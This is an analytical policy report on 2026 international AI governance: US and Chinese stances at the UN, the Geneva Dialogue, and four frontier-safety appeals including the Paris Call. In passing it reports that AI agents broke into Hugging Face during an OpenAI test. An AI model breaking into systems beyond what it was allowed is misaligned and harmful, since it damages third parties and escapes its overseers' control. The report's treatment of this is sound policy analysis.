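In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument that month. He said that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local", and called international efforts "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He accused the UN Dialogue, by name, of maintaining an atmosphere of fear, and warned that fear could hold back AI as he thinks it held back nuclear power for decades. He also argued that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established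 companies and shut out developing countries.

Kratsios offered other governments American technology instead, with loans from US agencies to help pay for it. Each country could then run its own systems under its own laws. In Geneva, the White House adviser Katie Strickland said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security fast enough to keep up.

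Critics have a stronger case that the UN bodies are symbolic than that they threaten self-determination, since a panel that summarises research cannot make decisions for Washington. But bodies without binding powers can gain influence later, when other governments copy their definitions into law or companies adopt their standards everywhere to save money. An administration that expects this, and expects China to influence the definitions, has a reason to object early, though objecting from outside leaves the drafting to others.

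Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working with other countries on particular security threats, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported. A convener who wants American participation would probably do better with a meeting on AI-enabled cyberattacks than with one on governance.

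### China's case for the UN

China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) based this on sovereign equality, saying that every country has a right to develop AI and help write the rules, and that governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". He also urged governments not to stretch the concept of national security and to stop AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said countries should be able to choose AI products without being forced to take sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026).

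Much of this appeals to poorer countries on its merits, and it also suits China. CSIS interprets Ma's remarks to the Security Council about "artificially imposed technological barriers" as a reference to American export controls, and argues that rules made by consensus would dilute American influence. Developing countries have a majority in the Assembly, and China speaks there alongside their largest group, the Group of 77.

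China gives up very little by supporting the UN while the UN cannot bind anyone. China's commitment would be easier to judge if the Assembly proposed inspections of Chinese data centres. China has also founded its own organisation, WAICO. Ma said that WAICO and the Dialogue would reinforce each other. That is possible, but China would have had less need for WAICO if it thought the UN was sufficient as the main channel.

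The American and Chinese governments both tell poorer countries that using AI comes first, and on this point they are closer than their speeches suggest. Many of those countries agree. Indonesia's minister summed up the country's position in Geneva as "capacity before compliance". The two powers disagree more about who should supply the capacity and whether the UN should be involved.

### What two days in Geneva produced

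Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers came. Attendance was far broader than at Bletchley Park.

The panel, made up of 40 experts chosen from every region, presented its first report. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel found the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

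The Dialogue's co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

1. AI could do a great deal for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs investment and cooperation.
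3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four mentions frontier models, testing before release or limits on what anyone may build. Almost any government could agree with all four, and the American delegate could have accepted most of the first.

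The meeting also produced some practical work. UN agencies launched an improved directory of more than 1,000 UN initiatives on AI. UNESCO's representative counted 623 initiatives for capacity-building. Only 87 of them involve more than one agency, which suggests that the UN itself has a coordination problem. Senegal spoke for a new network of training and research centres in countries that include China, Germany, India and Japan. Pakistan and Zimbabwe backed a global fund for AI, but nobody announced money for it in the closing session.

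Bahrain's minister said that his country was leading "exploratory work for initiating a study" of a global AI treaty, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. That is several steps away from a negotiation, but Bahrain's interest seems to extend beyond the speech, since it was one of the six states that signed the Paris Call four months later.

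In closing, Tammsaar said that the world had principles but lacked "practical mechanisms". In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, write that the scientists on the panel and the diplomats have no formal way to work together, and that there is no common baseline for safety. They propose building a baseline from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments, and setting up a trust fund, like the one for the UN's climate panel, to pay for poorer delegations to attend. They also want independent tests before developers release new systems, which would require powers that neither UN body has.

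### Whether the United States lost anything

The vote on the panel isolated the United States more visibly than any other vote on AI, since only Paraguay voted with it. There is little sign that the isolation harmed it. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American to a UN oversight body without holding a vote. Five months later, the United States spoke in Geneva like any other delegation.

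The United States' partnerships outside the UN kept growing. In June 2026 ten partners joined Pax Silica, a supply-chain group led by Washington. Among them were Costa Rica, which had helped negotiate the creation of the panel and the Dialogue, and El Salvador, which was about to co-chair the Dialogue. The European Union joined as well. These governments evidently saw no contradiction between joining the group and supporting a UN process that Washington opposed.

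The vote may still have harmed the United States. It has chips and models that other countries want, and might have attracted even more partners without that vote. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models, but their concern followed the suspension of Anthropic's models, not the vote.

Any loss to the United States is more likely to be slow. CSIS argues that the American withdrawal leaves a leadership gap that China is ready to fill. When the Dialogue opened in New York in September 2025, the US government stayed away, while Microsoft and Meta took part. The companies can protect some American interests there, but they can't vote on a mandate or nominate a co-chair. If other governments adopt the panel's terms and measurements, Washington will have had less say in them than it could have.

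CSIS expected American rejection to make the UN's Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, because the leading country in AI opposed it.

### Breadth and content

Fewer than 60 states negotiated the Council of Europe treaty, which sets out duties that only the European Union has so far accepted. The UN process brought together almost three times as many countries but created no duties. Including so many countries may have weakened the result, and CSIS describes the resolution that created the Dialogue as a minimum common denominator.

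The comparison is imperfect because the Council of Europe's committee had a mandate to write a treaty, and its members already shared a human rights convention and a court. The Dialogue had no mandate to negotiate anything. Broad membership may explain why the Assembly gave it such a weak mandate, but even a meeting of 20 states would not have produced a treaty under those terms. Guterres called in November for a global framework within a year, but neither UN body has the authority to negotiate one.

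Breadth seems to have weakened the UN's scientific work much less. The panel's experts did not need governments to approve each finding, and their report went well beyond capacity-building. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the report had also given the UN an account of safety and security. They also saw Geneva as the first real chance for many poorer countries to shape the global debate. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, similarly call the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other routes to cooperation are narrowing.

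The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has only one session left, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tammsaar relayed a challenge to governments to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" to that session. Each government could make such a commitment without 192 others agreeing on the wording. A government with frontier developers could promise independent tests of their models, or it could promise only to train more teachers, which would require nothing of the developers.

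## Four appeals for frontier AI safety, compared by who issued them

Between September and early December 2026, Norway and Finland, King Charles, France, and Barbados with the UN each made or hosted an appeal for safer AI, ahead of the UN Dialogue's second session. That summer, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, during a test OpenAI was running.

| Appeal | Who issued it | Main requests or promises | Deadline or enforcement |
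|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing before release, and perhaps an international body | No deadline |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six states and ten companies at first | Shared evaluation methods, incident alerts and ways to shut models down | No deadline |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Barbados and the UN | A call to action, and Guterres's request for a global framework | Framework within a year |
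| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | The Ditchley Foundation, after a meeting that King Charles called | Human responsibility for the most serious decisions, and fair sharing of benefits | No enforcement |

These appeals are easier to compare than summits held a year apart, because the technology and most of the governments in office were the same. But the wording, the guests and the kind of signatory changed along with the convener, and the later drafters could read the earlier texts. With only four cases and at least as many differences, nobody can tell which difference produced a given result. The most useful evidence comes from governments that signed two of the texts.

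### Norway and Finland collect signatures first

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, sought support for their call before publishing it in the opening week of the UN General Assembly. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Asking in private let Støre and Stubb avoid much of the risk of a public refusal. The call also took little effort to organise because it didn't need a venue or a closing session.

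*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) was first published with 22 names. Two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so the names represent 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the campaigning Future of Life Institute, gives 22, which may be a count of names.

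The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help.
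3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain levels of capability.

The leaders listed mandatory testing among the things companies should do, although only governments can make it mandatory. None of them promised in the text to pass a law requiring it. Most of their countries have no frontier developer, so the request would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies, whose governments had not signed.

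The third request is the most ambitious, even though the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" it. If an institution had to convene states whenever a model crossed a threshold, hosts would have much less choice of dates and themes. The institution would also need to know what the models can do before the public does, and that information belongs to the developers.

The signatories came from more than one camp. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are also founding members of China's WAICO. Estonia and Latvia signed in September, though they had not endorsed the A Coruña principles on military AI in February. If fear of annoying Washington held them back then, it did not stop them in September. The September appeal may also have been easier to sign because it dealt with companies' models and did not cover the two countries' armed forces.

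Stanciuc named six large absentees: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. France's absence is surprising, because President Macron had discussed AI regulation with Carney around the time Støre was recruiting him, and pressed for stronger controls at the UN that same week. He may have preferred to focus on the meeting he would host himself. Britain also had its own plans. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency.

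### What company heads told the Security Council

Macron's government had also urged the UN Security Council to take up AI, and the Council held a high-level meeting on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises speeches by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and three company heads.

Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. He asked governments for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

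Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and rapid reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked for common testing standards and a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security. He added that states should be able to verify one another's commitments.

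Developers have a commercial reason to want common standards. A company that tests a model for three months loses time to a rival that doesn't, unless both have to test. Large developers may also expect to influence the standards governments write. Neither reason makes the requests insincere, but governments should expect companies to prefer standards they can already meet.

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means, so the ban would add little to most governments' obligations. It could still help if it also required developers to test whether their models could help make these weapons.

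Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents had done, so that the wider world could learn from attacks like the one on his company. Altman, by contrast, wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share warnings. Delangue also warned against stories that spread fear, and argued that a few companies or countries should not control powerful AI. An agreement that kept the best models in fewer hands would worry him more than it would worry Altman or Amodei.

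The Security Council is the only forum in this comparison that could impose duties on every UN member. But the United States and China each have a veto there, so the Council cannot require either country to limit its own developers without that country's consent.

### What the Paris signatories promised

Macron held his meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Canadian list names six heads of state or government, including Macron and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney. All of their countries except France had already joined the Norwegian-Finnish call in September. The other 15 countries from that call, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, are not on the list. The Government.nl list has nine states and adds Britain and Japan, two large countries that, like France, had not joined the September call.

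The companies on the Canadian list were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four of them are American, although the United States did not sign. The four civil society organisations on the list were LawZero (which Bengio leads), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

The signatories' promises fall into three groups. First, governments, researchers and developers would set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with special attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They would publish their findings, except for sensitive material, in a standard format and create a public repository.

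In the second group, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to restrict, pause or shut down any model within their control, even during training or internal use. This covers an earlier stage than testing before release, since a company may use a model internally for months before the public sees it.

Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that lets outsiders test very little today could therefore claim that it was already keeping that promise.

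The signatories also promised to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this promise adds depends on where a company operates. Mistral already has to follow European law. The American scheme for early access to models is voluntary, so a developer that follows federal policy strictly can still decline to take part.

The third group covers warnings. The signatories would share information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and explore whether a new mechanism would help. Governments promised confidential channels for employees and other whistleblowers who report systemic risks.

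### Five governments, two texts

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, seven weeks apart. Their signatures are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the autumn's record.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release | Support for outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
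| Evaluators' access | Enough to judge the risks | Consistent with existing practices |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Governments and companies share information and alerts |
| Shutting models down | Nothing | Developers provide the means, even during training |
| Test results | Nothing specific | Publication in a standard format, unless sensitive |
| International body | UN members explore creating one | Nothing comparable |
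| Legal responsibility for harm | Nothing | Governments recognise that the law needs to clarify it |
| Deadline | None | None |

The September leaders asked for more on outside testing and international institutions than the Paris signatories did. But they were mostly asking others to act, while the Paris signatories were mostly promising to act themselves. A prime minister whose country has no frontier developer can ask for mandatory testing without worrying, as a chief executive must, about what the company's lawyers, shareholders and competitors will do with a signed document.

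The presence of the companies is therefore an obvious explanation for the weaker wording on tests, but there are others. France wrote the second text and may have wanted softer language itself, to protect Mistral or to keep the American government involved. The fifteen countries that left the group between September and November may also have included those that most wanted mandatory testing. The earlier drafts of the Paris Call would help settle this by showing when the phrase "where appropriate" appeared and who proposed it.

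The companies' participation also mattered because OpenAI can build a way to pause a model in training, which the Nordic governments could not provide by signing alone. The Paris text is therefore more useful in the short run if the developers do what they promised. If they don't, the five governments that signed both texts have no law based on either one.

### The King's meeting at Dumfries House

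In September, King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland. He asked them to consider whether they could agree on principles for AI that "serves human dignity and benefits societies", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks, then held further confidential discussions and published ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

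The unusually senior guests included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief (Faisal, 2026, *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, also attended. But the King was not acting for the British government. He called the meeting at the headquarters of his own charity (Dumfries House, 2026), and a British monarch can't commit the country to a policy.

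The principles put human responsibility and accountability at the centre of AI's development. Under them, people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, AI should serve people and the environment, and its benefits should be shared fairly. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation did not intend the principles to prescribe a system of regulation.

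Press reports differ on how firmly the companies committed themselves. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, states that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to all ten principles. Faisal also says the principles were agreed with people from these companies, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, but notes that they have no means of enforcement and no list of signatories. Without such a list, it is harder to accuse any one company of breaking a promise.

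Google, Nvidia and Amazon helped with the King's principles but were not on the list of companies that signed in Paris. The conflict between depth and breadth would predict this, since the principles ask for less and have no signatures. The companies may also have found it hard to refuse a private invitation from a king. Nvidia's absence from Paris is weaker evidence of the conflict than Google's, because Nvidia makes chips and is less obviously a company that should promise to shut down a frontier model.

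A politically neutral host may be useful for bringing competitors together. The King didn't have to attract investment or win an election, and he gave the companies three months of private talks. But the results suggest that such a host has limited power. The King couldn't offer access to a market or protection from rivals, and no government had agreed to turn the principles into law.

### Bridgetown and a one-year deadline

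Barbados and the UN held the last of the autumn's summits in Bridgetown on 23 November. Finland's transport and communications ministry said the summit's main message was that people should develop AI in a human-centred and well-governed way and pay more attention to sharing its benefits evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that the summit issued a call to action and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight.

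Guterres's appeal was the only one of the four with a deadline. A deadline helps even if governments miss it, because others can point to the failure. Canada's deadline for the landmine treaty did more than that, but Canada had partners ready to draft the text and host the negotiations, while Guterres had no negotiating conference in place.

The secretary-general also has little time to pursue it. He gave his farewell address to the General Assembly in September, and his term ends with the year. The deadline falls about eleven months into his successor's term, so his successor will have to decide how much effort to spend on it.

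Barbados has no frontier developer and could not have made a credible threat to anyone. It could offer a place where poorer countries did not feel like late additions to someone else's meeting. Because it worked with the UN, it also did not have to bring the largest powers to Bridgetown through its own influence. But the location does not affect what the United States and China would give up.

### How the absent powers responded

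President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when he spoke at the UN on 22 September, the day after the Norwegian-Finnish call appeared. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he heard the president argue that only beating China mattered. This is an opponent's paraphrase, but it is close to how other American officials have described the race.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, so the administration did not boycott the appeals altogether. According to Stanciuc, Macron then announced that everyone had made commitments on evaluation, warnings and responsibility. Any commitments Bessent made were not firm enough for the United States to sign.

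Ten days later, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In September he had objected to international governance of any kind, but in November he objected at least partly to how strict the rules might be. A convener could work with the November objection by proposing a modest text, but that would not answer the September one.

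In the take-it-or-leave-it model, a serious accident makes a pivotal state accept stricter rules. The break-in at Hugging Face was a fairly good test of this. Trump's tone softened by November, but the United States still signed neither the September text nor the much milder one from Paris. The accident may have raised the strictness Washington would accept, but not by enough. Or the administration may have concluded that American developers needed to move faster, in which case the model is wrong about the direction of the effect.

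The United States was willing to join other groups in the same weeks. Six days after the Paris Call, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that nine governments had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China.

China's reasons for staying out are less clear. It signed neither the September call nor the Paris one, although the September leaders had asked UN members to build on existing international mechanisms and Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. It may have objected to verification, which could mean foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. It may also have seen the call as a Western project, even with Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa among the signatories. On the day of the Paris meeting, its foreign ministry was promoting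 WAICO, where China has far more influence over the agenda.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the Security Council meeting without criticism and put the need for global cooperation in its headline. This suggests that Beijing is comfortable with the general idea, but it is poor evidence that China would accept any particular limit.

### Whether the Paris Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The criticism is fair in one important respect, because the signatories set no common limit on risk. The text requires developers to be able to shut a model down but doesn't specify when they must do so. The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further, since they could require a company to hold a model back. The Paris signatories praised those commitments but promised nothing similar.

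Still, observers can check some of the signatories' promises. By late 2027, they will be able to see whether a public repository of evaluations exists and whether governments have opened confidential channels for whistleblowers. These checks would show whether the signatories were doing any of the work they promised, but not whether frontier models had become safer.

In September, Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, made a broader complaint about all the speeches and appeals of the UN's opening week. He welcomed them but argued that every country should do four things at once: license AI systems before companies develop and release them, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, stop the development of the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies from its market if they don't meet basic safety requirements. Four days later, the institute's policy director,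 Mark Brakel, responded to the Norwegian-Finnish call by urging pressure on companies to limit the use of AI to improve AI.

Excluding companies from their markets is the part of this programme that the September signatories could start without Washington. Together, Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and the others have enough customers that losing them would matter to a developer. But their hospitals, banks and armed forces would lose access to leading models, perhaps before comparable ones were available, and the United States might retaliate. A government that signs an appeal has not yet accepted these losses and risks, and the September text included no request to do so.

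### What carried over to the next meeting

The conveners made some effort not to look like competitors. The Paris signatories named the Norwegian-Finnish call and the Security Council meeting among the efforts that had helped prepare for theirs. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the Bridgetown summit had also heeded that call, though she has an interest in saying so because Finland's president wrote it.

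Some requests were repeated more consistently than others. Leaders asked for shared reporting of serious incidents in September, all four Security Council speakers wanted some form of it, and the Paris signatories promised to work on it. The request for mandatory testing became conditional within seven weeks. The Paris signatories dropped the idea of an international institution, but Guterres revived something like it in Bridgetown when he asked for independent oversight. This doesn't prove that one text influenced the next, because incident reporting was a natural request after the summer's break-in.

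Britain may take the subject further. In September, Burnham spoke of a global agreement. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that London wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. These standards could form part of a global agreement, or they could replace it if other governments will accept only standards.

All six of the large absentees from the September call belong to the G20, including the United States and China. Only five of the 20 countries that first signed the call are members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. At the G20, Britain would therefore be negotiating with the states it most needs, but with far fewer of those that have already asked for mandatory testing. The G20 also works by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could weaken any text. Of the autumn's requests, shared reporting of serious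 incidents probably has the best chance there, because no company would have to hold back a model.
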